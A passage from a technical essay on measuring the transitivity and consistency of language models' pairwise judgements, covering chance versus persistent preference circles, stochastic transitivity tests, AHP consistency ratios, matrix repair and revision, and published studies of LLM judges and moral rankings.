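The next step is to count how many circles each pair appears in. The dog's list contains one circle of biscuit, pear and cheese, and four circles that include its choice of apple over meat. Those four arise because the dog chose meat over each of the other four foods, and each of those over apple. If it had chosen meat over apple, T would have been 1 instead of 5, and ζ would have been 0.875. The dog's low score therefore depends mostly on one answer, though this doesn't prove that the answer was a mistake.

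By the same count, with ties included, Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden's eight-option matrix has six inconsistent trios, and all six contain both the second and third options. The matrix records the second as 4 times as important as the third, and changing that 4 to 1/4 removes every contradiction. A program that entered a judge's answer in the wrong direction would produce this pattern, so the tester should read a language model's original reply before counting such a pair against it.

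## Telling chance contradictions from persistent ones

A judge's answers may form a circle by chance, even when the program has recorded them all correctly. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with probability 0.7 and A to C with probability 0.8. These tendencies are transitive. But if a tester asks about each pair once, and the answers are independent, the judge has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.098 chance of picking A over B, B over C and C over A, and a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072 chance of producing the opposite circle. So 17% of single passes contain a circle.

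A single pass can also miss a real circular preference. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7, its answers form a circle only 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of the time and look transitive the other 63%.

With more options, accidental circles are hard to avoid. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons, gives each option a weight and sets the probability of picking i over j at w_i/(w_i + w_j). If seven safety measures each have 7/3 the weight of the next, a judge that follows this model picks the better of two neighbours 70% of the time, the better of two measures two places apart 84% of the time, and the better of two measures further apart more often still. The choices it tends to make form no circles, but a single pass through all the pairs contains about two on average, for a ζ of 0.85.

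Repeating the questions makes chance contradictions much rarer. If the tester asks about each pair 11 times and takes the majority answer, the judge with seven measures averages about 0.05 circles. For the judge with three options, the chance of a circle falls from 17% to 1.6%.

### Transitivity in probabilities

For a judge whose answers vary, transitivity has to be a condition on probabilities. Write P(A,B) for the probability that the judge picks A over B. Both of the usual conditions apply to any three options for which P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½:

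- weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) ≥ ½;
- strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) ≥ max(P(A,B), P(B,C)).

If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 0.7, the result depends on P(A,C):

| P(A,C) | Weak | Strong | Chance of a circle in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | Yes | 17% |
| 0.6 | Yes | No | 25% |
| 0.4 | No | No | 33% |

The weak condition requires the judge's majority choices to form an order, possibly with ties. The strong condition also restricts the sizes of the probabilities. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), the strong condition should hold if every option has a position on a single scale and only the distance between positions affects the choice. A and C are at least as far apart as either is from B, so choosing between them should be at least as easy. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions.

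A ranking needs only the weak condition. The strong condition matters if a tester wants to explain the judge's choices by one set of scores plus random error. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* rejected that explanation for the models it tested.

The last column shows that one pass reveals little. A judge in the middle row has a definite order of priorities, but it produces circular preferences exactly as often as a judge that picks at random.

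### Estimating the probabilities

The simplest estimate of P(A,B) is the share of answers that pick A, but it is imprecise when there are few answers. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10, so an estimate of 0.5 or 0.9 wouldn't be very surprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

This calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the probability stays the same throughout. These assumptions are harder to meet with people, who remember their earlier answers. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky asked each participant about ten pairs of gambles, 20 times per pair, with other questions in between. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) recommends putting such decoys between all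 the pairs, so that each pair's answers can be treated as independent. Independence is easier to achieve with a language model, which has no memory of earlier questions if each one comes in a new prompt. To keep the probability constant, the tester still has to make sure that the company doesn't update the model during the test.

Setting the temperature to 0 avoids the variation, but it makes weak preferences look certain. At a temperature of 1, a model samples tokens according to their probabilities. Lower settings favour the more likely token, and at 0 the model always picks it. When the answer is one of two tokens, a temperature of 0.1 turns a 55% preference into 88% and a 70% preference into more than 99.9%.

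At temperature 0, if the answer is a single token, one call gives the choice that the model would make most often, so any circular preference comes from the model's tendencies on those prompts and not from unlucky sampling. This doesn't hold for a model that reasons first, because picking the most likely token at every step may not lead to the most likely conclusion. Temperature 0 also hides how strong a preference is. A choice the model would make 51% of the time looks the same as one it would make 99% of the time, and a small change of wording that moves 51% to 49% would reverse the answer.

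Repeating a question at temperature 0 doesn't help to tell chance contradictions from persistent ones, because identical replies are copies of one observation. A standard significance test would treat 20 of them as independent and give a p-value of about one in a million. Token probabilities show how close each choice is, but they still depend on the prompt. Wasson and colleagues used them to study moral choices, and although an identical prompt gives identical values every time, reversing the options changed most of the results. It seems best to sample at the temperature the judge will use in practice, and to vary the order of the options and the wording deliberately.

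The tester then has to decide whether to pool the answers from different prompts. Averaging the two presentation orders removes a constant position bias, but it can also create a circle. Wasson and colleagues give a numerical example, which could describe one judge's answers in two orders:

| | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | A, B, C |
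| Second order | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Circle |

The judge has a clear ranking in each order, and the circle appears only in the average. Averaging can also hide circles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* therefore repeated its analysis separately for every combination of wording and order. A tester with only seven measures can easily do the same.

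### Testing a suspected circle

Suppose a judge's pooled answers suggest that it prefers evaluations to security, security to interpretability, and interpretability to evaluations. To show that this circle is not due to chance, the tester has to show that, for all three pairs, the judge's probability of choosing the apparently preferred item is above one half. The p-value for each pair is the chance that a judge with no preference between the two items would favour the same one at least as often.

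| Link | Answers in that direction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations over security | 18 of 20 | 0.0002 |
| Security over interpretability | 17 of 20 | 0.001 |
| Interpretability over evaluations | 13 of 20 | 0.13 |

The circle exists only if all three preferences do, and two strong preferences can't show that the third exists. The p-value for the circle is therefore the largest of the three p-values, 0.13, so the evidence for it is weak. Multiplying the three values, which would give about one in 30 million, would be a serious mistake.

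This is an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger. The tester runs each test separately and accepts the overall conclusion only if every one succeeds. Because all three tests must succeed, they need no correction for multiple testing. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that corrections are for cases where any one of several results would be enough to make a claim.

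However, the test often misses real circles. With 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, each link needs at least 15 answers in the circle's direction to reach the 5% level. If the judge favors that direction with probability 0.7 on each link, all three links reach 15 only about 7% of the time. With 60 answers per pair, the test detects the circle about 80% of the time. Ten samples in each order are therefore enough to find strong circles, but not moderate ones.

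Searching a whole list for circles requires a correction for multiple testing. Five options allow 20 circles, because each of the ten trios can go round in two directions, and seven options allow 70. The simplest correction for seven options divides the 5% level by 70, giving about 0.0007, so each link would need at least 18 answers out of 20. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/70, the next with 0.05/69, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Multiple testing* (2026) describes Holm's procedure as a case of closed testing, a family of methods that keep the chance of even one false discovery below the chosen level.

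Since answers are easy to collect, the tester can do better by using the first batch only to find suspicious circles and then collecting new answers for those. If the tester picks one circle, the new test needs no correction, and 15 out of 20 on each link is enough. If the tester picks three, the simple correction divides by three instead of 70, and each link needs 16 out of 20.

New answers also remove a selection bias. Circles stand out in the first batch partly because chance exaggerated the preferences, so their links will tend to look weaker the second time. Collecting some of the new answers with a new paraphrase would show whether the circle depends on the original wording.

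Finding no significant circle doesn't establish that the judge is transitive, since the test may have had too few answers to detect one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that the judge violates weak stochastic transitivity. This test supports transitivity only if the answers are strong enough to reject that hypothesis.

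For each possible circle, Toyoda's test measures how strongly the answers contradict it. A link contributes only if most answers go against it, in which case it adds

2n × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))],

where n is the number of answers for the pair and p is the share that went the circle's way. The test statistic is the lowest total for any circle on the list, and a value above 4.23 supports transitivity at the 5% level. Perhaps surprisingly, that cut-off is the same for any number of options.

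Suppose the judge from the start of this section gives exactly its expected answers in 20 repetitions: 14 for A over B, 14 for B over C and 16 for A over C. The circle that runs A, B, C and back to A conflicts with one majority, which adds 7.7. The opposite circle conflicts with the other two, which add 3.3 each, for a total of 6.6. The judge passes based on the lower total, 6.6. This is only an illustration, because the cut-off assumes large samples and Toyoda's simulations began at 100 answers per pair. The test also needs the same number of answers for every pair, which is a problem if the model refuses some questions.

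Even a confirmed circle has more than one explanation. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an academic who meets a student three times a week. Each time, she chooses between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30. Each preference is just significant at the 5% level. But she always chooses the place nearest to where she has been teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, and the circle appears only when the student combines the choices from different days.

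A language model could also produce a persistent circle if it gave more weight to severity in some samples and to cost in others. So a persistent circle rules out one fixed ranking with random errors, but it doesn't show that the model was incoherent in any single sample.

### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

Repeating the whole set of questions also shows whether the final ranking stays the same. Pokharel and colleagues argue that this is separate from consistency within a run, and that a tester should measure both. They use ζ within a run and Kendall's τ between runs. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. With seven measures, swapping two neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.90.

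In extreme cases, a judge can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a judge that picks a new order at random for each run, and sticks to it throughout that run, has a ζ of 1 every time but an average τ of 0. The reverse happens when a judge always gives the same circular answers. Its ζ is low, but its τ is 1 as long as the program breaks ties the same way each time.

Pokharel and colleagues also simulated less extreme judges with the Bradley–Terry model. At a ζ of 0.5, the average τ between two runs was about 0.55 with 20 options and 0.79 with 100, because each option in a longer list takes part in more comparisons. In their simulation with 30 options, the share of pairs sampled hardly affected the average estimate of ζ, but τ rose from 0.55 with a fifth of the pairs to 1 with all of them. It reached 1 because both runs drew on the same set of answers and so had identical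 data once they used every pair, whereas new answers would still have varied.

They then tested three language models on the housing and emergency decisions. The housing data came from assessments of 325 single adults, 561 young people and 698 families who were homeless in St. Louis. The models had to pick which of two households was more likely to need homeless services again within two years. The emergency data came from 500 visits to a Boston emergency department.

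The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All three date from 2024 or early 2025 and are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

For each list, the models first compared all 435 pairs of 30 representative cases. They then ranked the full list twice, each time comparing a new random 40% of the pairs. For the families, each run took about 97,000 comparisons. The table shows the full-list results for three of the four lists.

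| | Llama ζ | Llama τ | DeepSeek ζ | DeepSeek τ | Qwen ζ | Qwen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Young people** | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| **Families** | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.930 |
| **Emergency patients** | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ on all four lists. Qwen had the highest τ on all four, but the lowest ζ on every list except the one for single adults. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that a tester who used only one measure could choose the wrong model.

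The general point is sound, but Qwen's four first places overstate its advantage. Its τ was only about 0.002 higher than Llama's for both the young people and the emergency patients, and each τ compares just two runs. The gap is substantial for the families, where Qwen's two rankings disagreed on 3.5% of pairs and Llama's on 6%. The differences in ζ are more convincing because they are larger and each model scored nearly the same in both runs.

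The τ values also mix several kinds of variation. The two runs used different samples of pairs, and the program chose at random which case to show first. Pokharel and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, so most of the disagreement probably came from these two sources and not from a model changing its answer to an identical prompt. A tester with seven measures can remove both sources by asking about every pair in both orders in every run.

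The 30-case trial predicted ζ for the full list quite well, but not τ. When Pokharel and colleagues used only 40% of the trial's pairs, to match the full lists, τ was almost always much lower than for the full list. Each case in the trial then had about 12 comparisons, while each family in the full list had about 280. A single pass over seven safety measures gives only six comparisons per measure, so the ranking may change from run to run even if ζ is high.

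Pokharel and colleagues also examined how the share of trios that form circles changes as a list grows. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the share falls, because most trios in a long list include options that are far apart and so easy to distinguish. The seven-measure judge described earlier has circles in 5.9% of its trios, but with 30 options at the same spacing the figure would be 0.4%. In the real data, the share stayed roughly constant, between 2% and 5% depending on the model and the list. They take this as evidence that language models' errors don't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which mistakes occur mainly on close pairs.

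That conclusion doesn't follow. They made the shorter lists by picking cases at random from the full ones, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of circular trios as the full list, whatever the judge is like. A Bradley–Terry judge would therefore also have shown a constant share in this test. Adding options widens the scale in their model, but adding households in their data only puts more of them in the same range.

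They advise running a small complete trial first. If ζ is high but τ is low, the tester should collect more comparisons. If ζ is low, they say, more data won't help. That is true of comparing new pairs, but asking about the same pairs again can help. The seven-measure judge has an average ζ of 0.85 in a single pass, and taking the majority of 11 answers raises it above 0.99. If ζ stays low as the answers accumulate, the contradictions are persistent, and the tester can look for the pairs responsible.

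## Consistency ratios of matrices made by language models

Several research projects have had language models fill in AHP matrices. Most aimed to produce usable weights rather than to test the model, so they corrected inconsistent matrices before using them. Only two published enough to show how consistent the model was on its first attempt. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) is not one of them. It reports how often models answered legal questions correctly using AHP, but gives no consistency ratios for their matrices.

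The table compares five of these projects. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* presents DualJudge, a system for grading other models' answers.

| Project | Models | What they compared | Items per matrix | Form of the answers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CritLens* | GPT-5.2 | Criteria for 20 decisions | 2 to 6 | Whole matrix, 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
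| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-5.2 | Criteria for choosing a family hotel | Varies | Whole matrix, 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| *Not All Criteria Matter* | Mainly GPT-4.1 | Criteria in grading rubrics | Varies with the rubric | One pair at a time, both orders, winner or neutral | Differs by benchmark |
| DualJudge | Two gpt-oss and two Qwen3.5 models | Criteria for grading answers in 17 subjects | Varies | A number from 1 to 9 and a confidence score for each pair | 0.15 |
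| Han and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and three small open models | Criteria for legal questions | 3 to 5 | Pairwise comparisons, 1 to 9 | 0.10, for people only |

### First attempts

For *CritLens*, GPT-5.2 worked on decisions in areas such as travel, education, health and finance. For each decision, it proposed four to six criteria, split each criterion into two to four sub-criteria, and filled in a matrix for every group. Of the 117 matrices, 67 (57.3%) had a consistency ratio of 0.10 or less. The mean ratio was 0.105 and the highest was 0.404.

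The pass rate overstates the model's consistency, because most of these matrices were small. Each decision had one top-level matrix, so the other 97 compared only two to four sub-criteria. A two-item matrix can't be inconsistent, and more than a fifth of random three-item matrices pass. If groups of two, three and four were equally common, a judge that answered at random would have passed about a third of the time. GPT-5.2 also wrote each matrix as a whole, so it could have made its later answers agree with its earlier ones, but 50 matrices still failed.

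However, the failures are less serious than they sound. A circle among three items has a ratio of at least 0.43 if the answers are whole numbers, and no matrix scored above 0.404, so none of the three-item matrices can have contained a circle. In the matrices that failed, the model had put the criteria in a possible order but chosen numbers that didn't fit together.

Wu and three colleagues, who also built *CritLens*, tested three models on the criteria for choosing a family hotel. They gave each model about 20 expert documents and used two methods, running each five times. In the first, a single model wrote the matrices directly. In the second, several copies of the model took on different roles and negotiated. The second method is based on an earlier project by Svoboda and Lande, in which GPT-4 played a panel of cybersecurity experts.

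| Model | Single model: passed | Single model: mean ratio | Single model: highest | Panel: passed | Panel: mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 0.169 | 0.751 | 0% | 0.290 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0.141 | 1.392 | 100% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 0.043 | 0.317 | 100% | 0.011 |

The larger Llama model passed nearly as often as GPT-5.2, but its mean ratio was three times as high, partly because of one matrix with a ratio of 1.392, which is worse than the average for random answers. The pass rates fit 20 matrices out of 23 for Llama and 31 out of 35 for GPT-5.2. If Llama had 23, that matrix accounts for 0.06 of its mean of 0.141. With so few matrices, the pass rate, the mean and the highest ratio are best considered together.

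GPT-5.2 passed 57% of the time in one of the two projects and 89% in the other, with the same limit and scale. The second project used a single decision and supplied documents, and its matrices may have been a different size, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. But the pass rate isn't a fixed property of the model, and we can't predict from either figure how GPT-5.2 would do on safety measures. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models.

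In the panels, several copies of a model negotiate until they agree, so the ratio measures the consistency of their agreed judgments. It doesn't show whether any one copy would answer separate questions consistently. Negotiation also requires a sufficiently capable model. With the smallest model, every matrix failed, and Wu and colleagues think the copies were misleading one another.

### Repairing a matrix

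Repair means changing an inconsistent matrix by algorithm, without consulting the judge, while revision means asking the judge again. Both usually lower the ratio, and descriptions of AHP software often call both "correction".

The repair algorithm in *CritLens* starts from a set of target weights, fills each cell with the ratio between two of them, and rounds it to a value on Saaty's scale. If rounding pushes the matrix's consistency ratio above 0.10, the algorithm adjusts the cells that affect it most until the matrix passes. It stays on Saaty's scale to keep the result readable, since people can check "3 times as important" more easily than "2.37 times". After repair, all 117 matrices passed, with a mean consistency ratio of 0.007 and a maximum of 0.037. These values are far below the limit, probably because a matrix of rounded weight ratios is nearly consistent before any adjustment.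 The experiment compared consistency ratios before and after repair but didn't count how many of the model's answers had changed.

Wu and colleagues repair matrices in a similar way. Several copies of the model each fill in a matrix, and a program takes the geometric mean of their answers. It then finds the weights whose ratios are closest to those means, measured by the squared differences of their logarithms. A "leader" model can set rules for the weights, for example that safety must weigh at least three times as much as cost. The program then puts the ratios of the weights back on the 1 to 9 scale. With this method, even the smallest Llama model passed every time.

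That 100% pass rate is not evidence about Llama's consistency, because the procedure would produce a passing matrix from almost any answers, including random ones. For example, if a judge ranks three measures in a circle, each twice as important as the next, its matrix has a ratio of 0.43. The weights that best fit these answers are equal, so the repaired matrix contains only 1s and has a ratio of 0.

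DualJudge shows how relying on a repaired consistency ratio can be misleading. When an answer differs sharply from the value the other answers imply, DualJudge replaces it with that value. If the ratio is still above 0.15, it discards the matrix and has the model make the comparisons again. This limit is looser than Saaty's. With three criteria, for example, it accepts an answer of 2 where the other two answers imply 6, which Saaty's limit rejects.

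Allowing retries also lets weak judges pass. With three criteria, a judge that answers at random has at least a two-in-three chance of meeting Saaty's limit within five attempts, and a better chance if the limit is 0.15. A passing matrix is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many attempts came before it.

DualJudge then combines the AHP score with a score that the model gives directly. The method section of *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* gives the AHP score a weight of e^(−7 × CR), although the introduction describes a simple average. Every ratio in this formula is within the limit, so it must be the ratio after any repair. A matrix repaired from 0.40 to 0.01 would therefore get a weight of 0.93, while one that scored 0.08 without repair would get only 0.57, even though the first judge contradicted itself more.

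### Matrices that can't fail

Some matrices are consistent because of how the researchers build them. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) uses AHP to combine several scores for a piece of text, such as a product review. A small language model scores each review from 1 to 5 on criteria such as expertise and specific detail. A program then measures how well each criterion separates, for example, the reviews with the most helpful votes from those with the fewest. It converts the differences between these measurements into pairwise ratios and puts them in a matrix. The model never judges which criterion matters more. Bang and colleagues say that this construction "enforces consistency by design", which is sensible in a scoring system but means that a low consistency ratio results from the formula and isn't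 evidence that the model judges consistently.

The same thing happens when a method uses too few comparisons. *Improving AHP Consistency through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak, 2025) describes recent proposals in which a person evaluates all the criteria and then compares only neighbouring ones. With five safety measures, this gives only four comparisons, which cannot conflict with each other, so the ratio is always 0. An early mistake spreads through the whole matrix undetected. Maceika and colleagues object that such methods throw away useful information, because a high ratio can be a sign that someone has misunderstood the criteria.

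### Asking the judge again

*Not All Criteria Matter* has GPT-4.1 revise its comparisons if the consistency ratio is too high. The model compares every pair of criteria again, given all its earlier choices and reasons. Revision is limited to one round, and the new matrix replaces the old one only if its ratio is lower.

The revision prompt states that the model's earlier judgements may be wrong, that a request for review doesn't mean they are, and that the model shouldn't invent a preference just to remove a conflict. It also marks the pairs whose winner changed with the order. This gives the model a chance to correct a misreading of a criterion.

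The rule for accepting the new matrix is less carefully designed. The program enters the same number for every win, so if that number is 3, a ranking of three criteria with no contradictions has a consistency ratio of 0.12. If the model's choice between the top two criteria changes in the second round depending on which is presented first, the program enters a 1 for that pair and the ratio falls to 0. The program would keep the second matrix even though the model had become less reliable. A fall in the ratio may therefore mean that the model resolved a contradiction, or only that it stopped choosing consistently between two criteria.

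Even a genuine improvement in the ratio doesn't show that the judge's separate judgements were consistent with one another, because the judge could see its own contradictions when it made the second matrix. An audit should report the first matrix's ratio, and also the second's if anyone plans to use the revised weights.

Maceika and colleagues propose using a language model to help a person revise their judgements. The person fills in a matrix, and software calculates its consistency ratio. If the ratio is too high, the model explains which answers clash and prompts the person to reconsider. Maceika and colleagues prefer this to repairing the matrix with an algorithm, because an algorithm treats the person's judgements as noise and may return a consistent matrix that the person doesn't agree with.

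They give one example of the idea but haven't tested it on people. They took a matrix of four criteria for construction projects and reversed one answer, so that psychological criteria became three times as important as economic ones instead of a third as important. This raised the consistency ratio to 0.223. They then asked ChatGPT 5.2 to explain the problem in 100 words. It pointed to two sets of three criteria, and the pair common to both was the one the researchers had reversed. Restoring the original answer would lower the ratio to about 0.002.

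The explanation contained a mistake, though. The matrix rated psychological criteria 3 times as important as economic ones, and economic and strategic criteria as equal. ChatGPT concluded that psychological criteria should be "close to" strategic ones, but those ratings imply that psychological criteria should be 3 times as important. A person who followed that advice might have changed the wrong answer. A program that lists the conflicting trios would be a safer way to find the suspicious pair, and the language model could then describe the conflict.

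Revision and repair can be hard to tell apart in practice. In a trial of *CritLens*, a management professor choosing hotels in Paris saw a ratio of 0.183 for one group of criteria. A display showed that cancellation flexibility was the main source of the conflict. The professor lowered one of the numbers while watching the display, and after three adjustments the ratio was 0.080. The professor made these changes but was guided by the display, so it is hard to know whether the number the professor settled on expressed a real view or only removed the warning.

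### Whether correction improves the weights

The best argument for correcting a matrix is that doing so may give better weights, and there is some evidence that revision does. *Not All Criteria Matter* tested this on six benchmarks of questions, each with two answers and a label for the better one. A second model checked which criteria each answer met, and the weights combined these checks into a score for the answer. The table shows how often the better answer scored higher.

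| Benchmark | Equal weights | AHP weights, no revision | AHP weights, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| RM-Chat | 0.740 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.762 |

Revision helped on five benchmarks and made no difference on JudgeBench. The average gain was less than one percentage point, compared with nearly two points from using pairwise weights instead of equal ones. But on Chat-Hard, the unrevised weights did no better than equal weights, so the whole improvement came from revision. Lowering the limit, which sent more matrices back to the model, generally raised accuracy further.

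Two things weaken this evidence. The researchers chose the limit separately for each benchmark. If they chose it on the same questions they used for the test, the version with revision could hardly do worse than the version without it, because a high enough limit switches revision off. The experiment also doesn't show that greater consistency caused the improvement. The second round gave the model its earlier reasons and the full set of comparisons, which might have improved its answers even if the first matrix had been perfectly consistent. A fairer test would give every matrix a second round, whatever its ratio, and measure whether the inconsistent ones improved more.

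The evidence for repair is weaker. Wu and colleagues had their system rank 20 hotels with and without the consistency step. They scored the rankings with NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a ranking puts the best options in its top five. The system scored 0.993 with the step and 0.977 without it. But in their main experiment, the full system scored only 0.974 on the same task. The difference between these two runs of the full system (0.019) is larger than the difference they attribute to the consistency step (0.016), so the result could easily be due to chance.

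Their other figures show that a lower ratio doesn't guarantee a better ranking. With GPT-5.2, the negotiating panel had a mean ratio of 0.011 on the hotel criteria, against 0.043 for the single model. Yet the panel did worse in the ranking experiment for family hotels, scoring 0.912 against the single model's 0.950. The two methods also chose different criteria, which may explain the difference.

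For someone who only needs weights, a round of revision seems worth trying, since it takes little effort and the results so far tend to favour it. Repair is harder to recommend unless the person responsible for the decision reviews and accepts the changed answers.

### Comparing models with people

These studies don't provide a fair comparison with human experts' pass rate on similar matrices. The closest figure comes from Han and colleagues, who had law students apply AHP to legal questions. Ten pairs of students each worked on two sets of questions, choosing three to seven criteria and comparing them two at a time. The researchers threw out 12 of the 20 sets of judgements, including all those on privacy policies, because the criteria were invalid or the answers inconsistent.

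Some of the 12 may have failed because of their criteria rather than their ratios, so this result can't be read as a human pass rate of 40%. The students were also learning the method, worked in pairs and chose their own criteria. The researchers held the students to a limit of 0.10 but published no ratios for the models, so the students' and models' consistency can't be compared, even on the same legal questions.

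One matrix they print as an example shows how easily a sensible person can fail. A group of students rated the subject of a text 5 times as important as its level of precision, precision 5 times as important as consistent wording, and the subject 7 times as important as consistent wording. The order of importance is clear, but the consistency ratio is 0.158. To be perfectly consistent with the first two answers, the last would have to be 25, and the scale stops at 9. Even an answer of 9 would have given a ratio of 0.101, just over the limit of 0.1. So with three criteria, anyone who rates the first "strongly more important" than the second, and the second "strongly more important" than the third, will fail whatever they answer for the last comparison.

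The study of six challenges that AI poses to society gave people and chatbots the same matrix to fill in, but its average human consistency ratio left out the most inconsistent people. A fair comparison would count everyone's first attempt.

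## How transitive language models' rankings have been

Studies that test only the order of a model's choices, not their strength, cover more models and far more comparisons than the AHP projects. In most of these studies, models judge answers to questions. In others, they choose between values, which is closer to ranking safety measures.

### Judging answers

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges of answers that other models had written to the same instruction. Each judge compared three answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the resulting preference probabilities. One measure was the percentage of instructions on which the averaged preferences were not transitive. Some trios of answers came from models of clearly different quality, and others came from models that were about equally good.

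| Quality of the models that wrote the answers | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar, one clearly worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other about twice as often when the three models being compared were similar as when there were clear gaps between them. Safety measures on a list will usually be similar in importance too, because they have to be roughly so to fit on Saaty's scale. A tester should therefore expect more circular judgments from such a list than from one with obvious winners and losers.

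GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern, probably because it could hardly tell the answers apart. It formed circles not much less often than the 25% expected from random choices, and swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences changed less often, but it still formed some circles on instructions where all three stayed the same after the swap, so position bias can't fully explain the circles.

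If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, the hard measure counts it as intransitive whether it picks A over C 49% of the time or never. The study adds a soft measure, which uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each probability from the other two and averages the gaps between the predicted and actual probabilities. For example, a judge that picks A over B with probability 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, and one that picks B over C with probability 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1. The predicted odds for A over C are then 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. If the judge picks A over C only 60% of the time, its choices are transitive but far from the prediction. The soft measure applies Saaty's cardinal consistency to odds instead of ratings. GPT-4-Turbo scored worst on this measure too when the three models were similar.

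When GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models were averaged over all the instructions, none of the 1,140 trios still formed a circle. But the sizes of the preferences still conflicted enough to affect the rankings. When the models were ranked by their win rates against a single opponent, only a fifth of them kept the same place whichever opponent was used. Comparing every safety measure with one reference measure to save money could cause the same problem.

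Changing the prompt didn't help much. Adding a checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of circular rankings, but letting the judge declare ties increased it. Allowing ties seems right for safety measures, but it may therefore produce more inconsistency than forcing a choice.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three newer judges on long answers to questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They asked each judge three times at temperature 0 and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of the trios they counted, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. All three agreed with human preferences between 68% and 69% of the time, even though Gemini's violation rate was more than three times GPT-4o's.

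These percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's, because Jahan and colleagues left out trios in which the judge's first two answers had already ruled out a circle. Leaving out those trios raises the percentage that are circular. A judge choosing at random would produce circles in at least 33% of the trios they counted, compared with 25% of all trios.

*ELSPR* reports a far higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it measures the share of answers involved in contradictions, not the share of trios that are circular. The two percentages aren't directly comparable. In the five-measure matrix with a circle at the top, one trio in ten is circular, but three of the five measures belong to the circle, so the same judge would score 10% if we counted trios and 60% if we counted measures. *ELSPR* also records a tie whenever a verdict changes with the order of the answers, and these ties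 can link answers into a contradictory group without any circle of clear preferences.

### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested whether five models could rank violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They used one-sentence scenarios that people had already rated for wrongness. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are, which violates loyalty.

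The study sorted the scenarios into six blocks, from most to least severe, each with one violation of each of the seven principles. Each model judged which situation was morally worse in all 21 pairs within a block, with every pair shown in both orders. Six blocks and two orders gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all. The models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The design would suit a test of seven safety measures almost exactly, although judging which act is worse is a different task from judging which policy would do more good.

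The researchers took each choice from the model's first-token probabilities and compared every set with three models of transitive choice:

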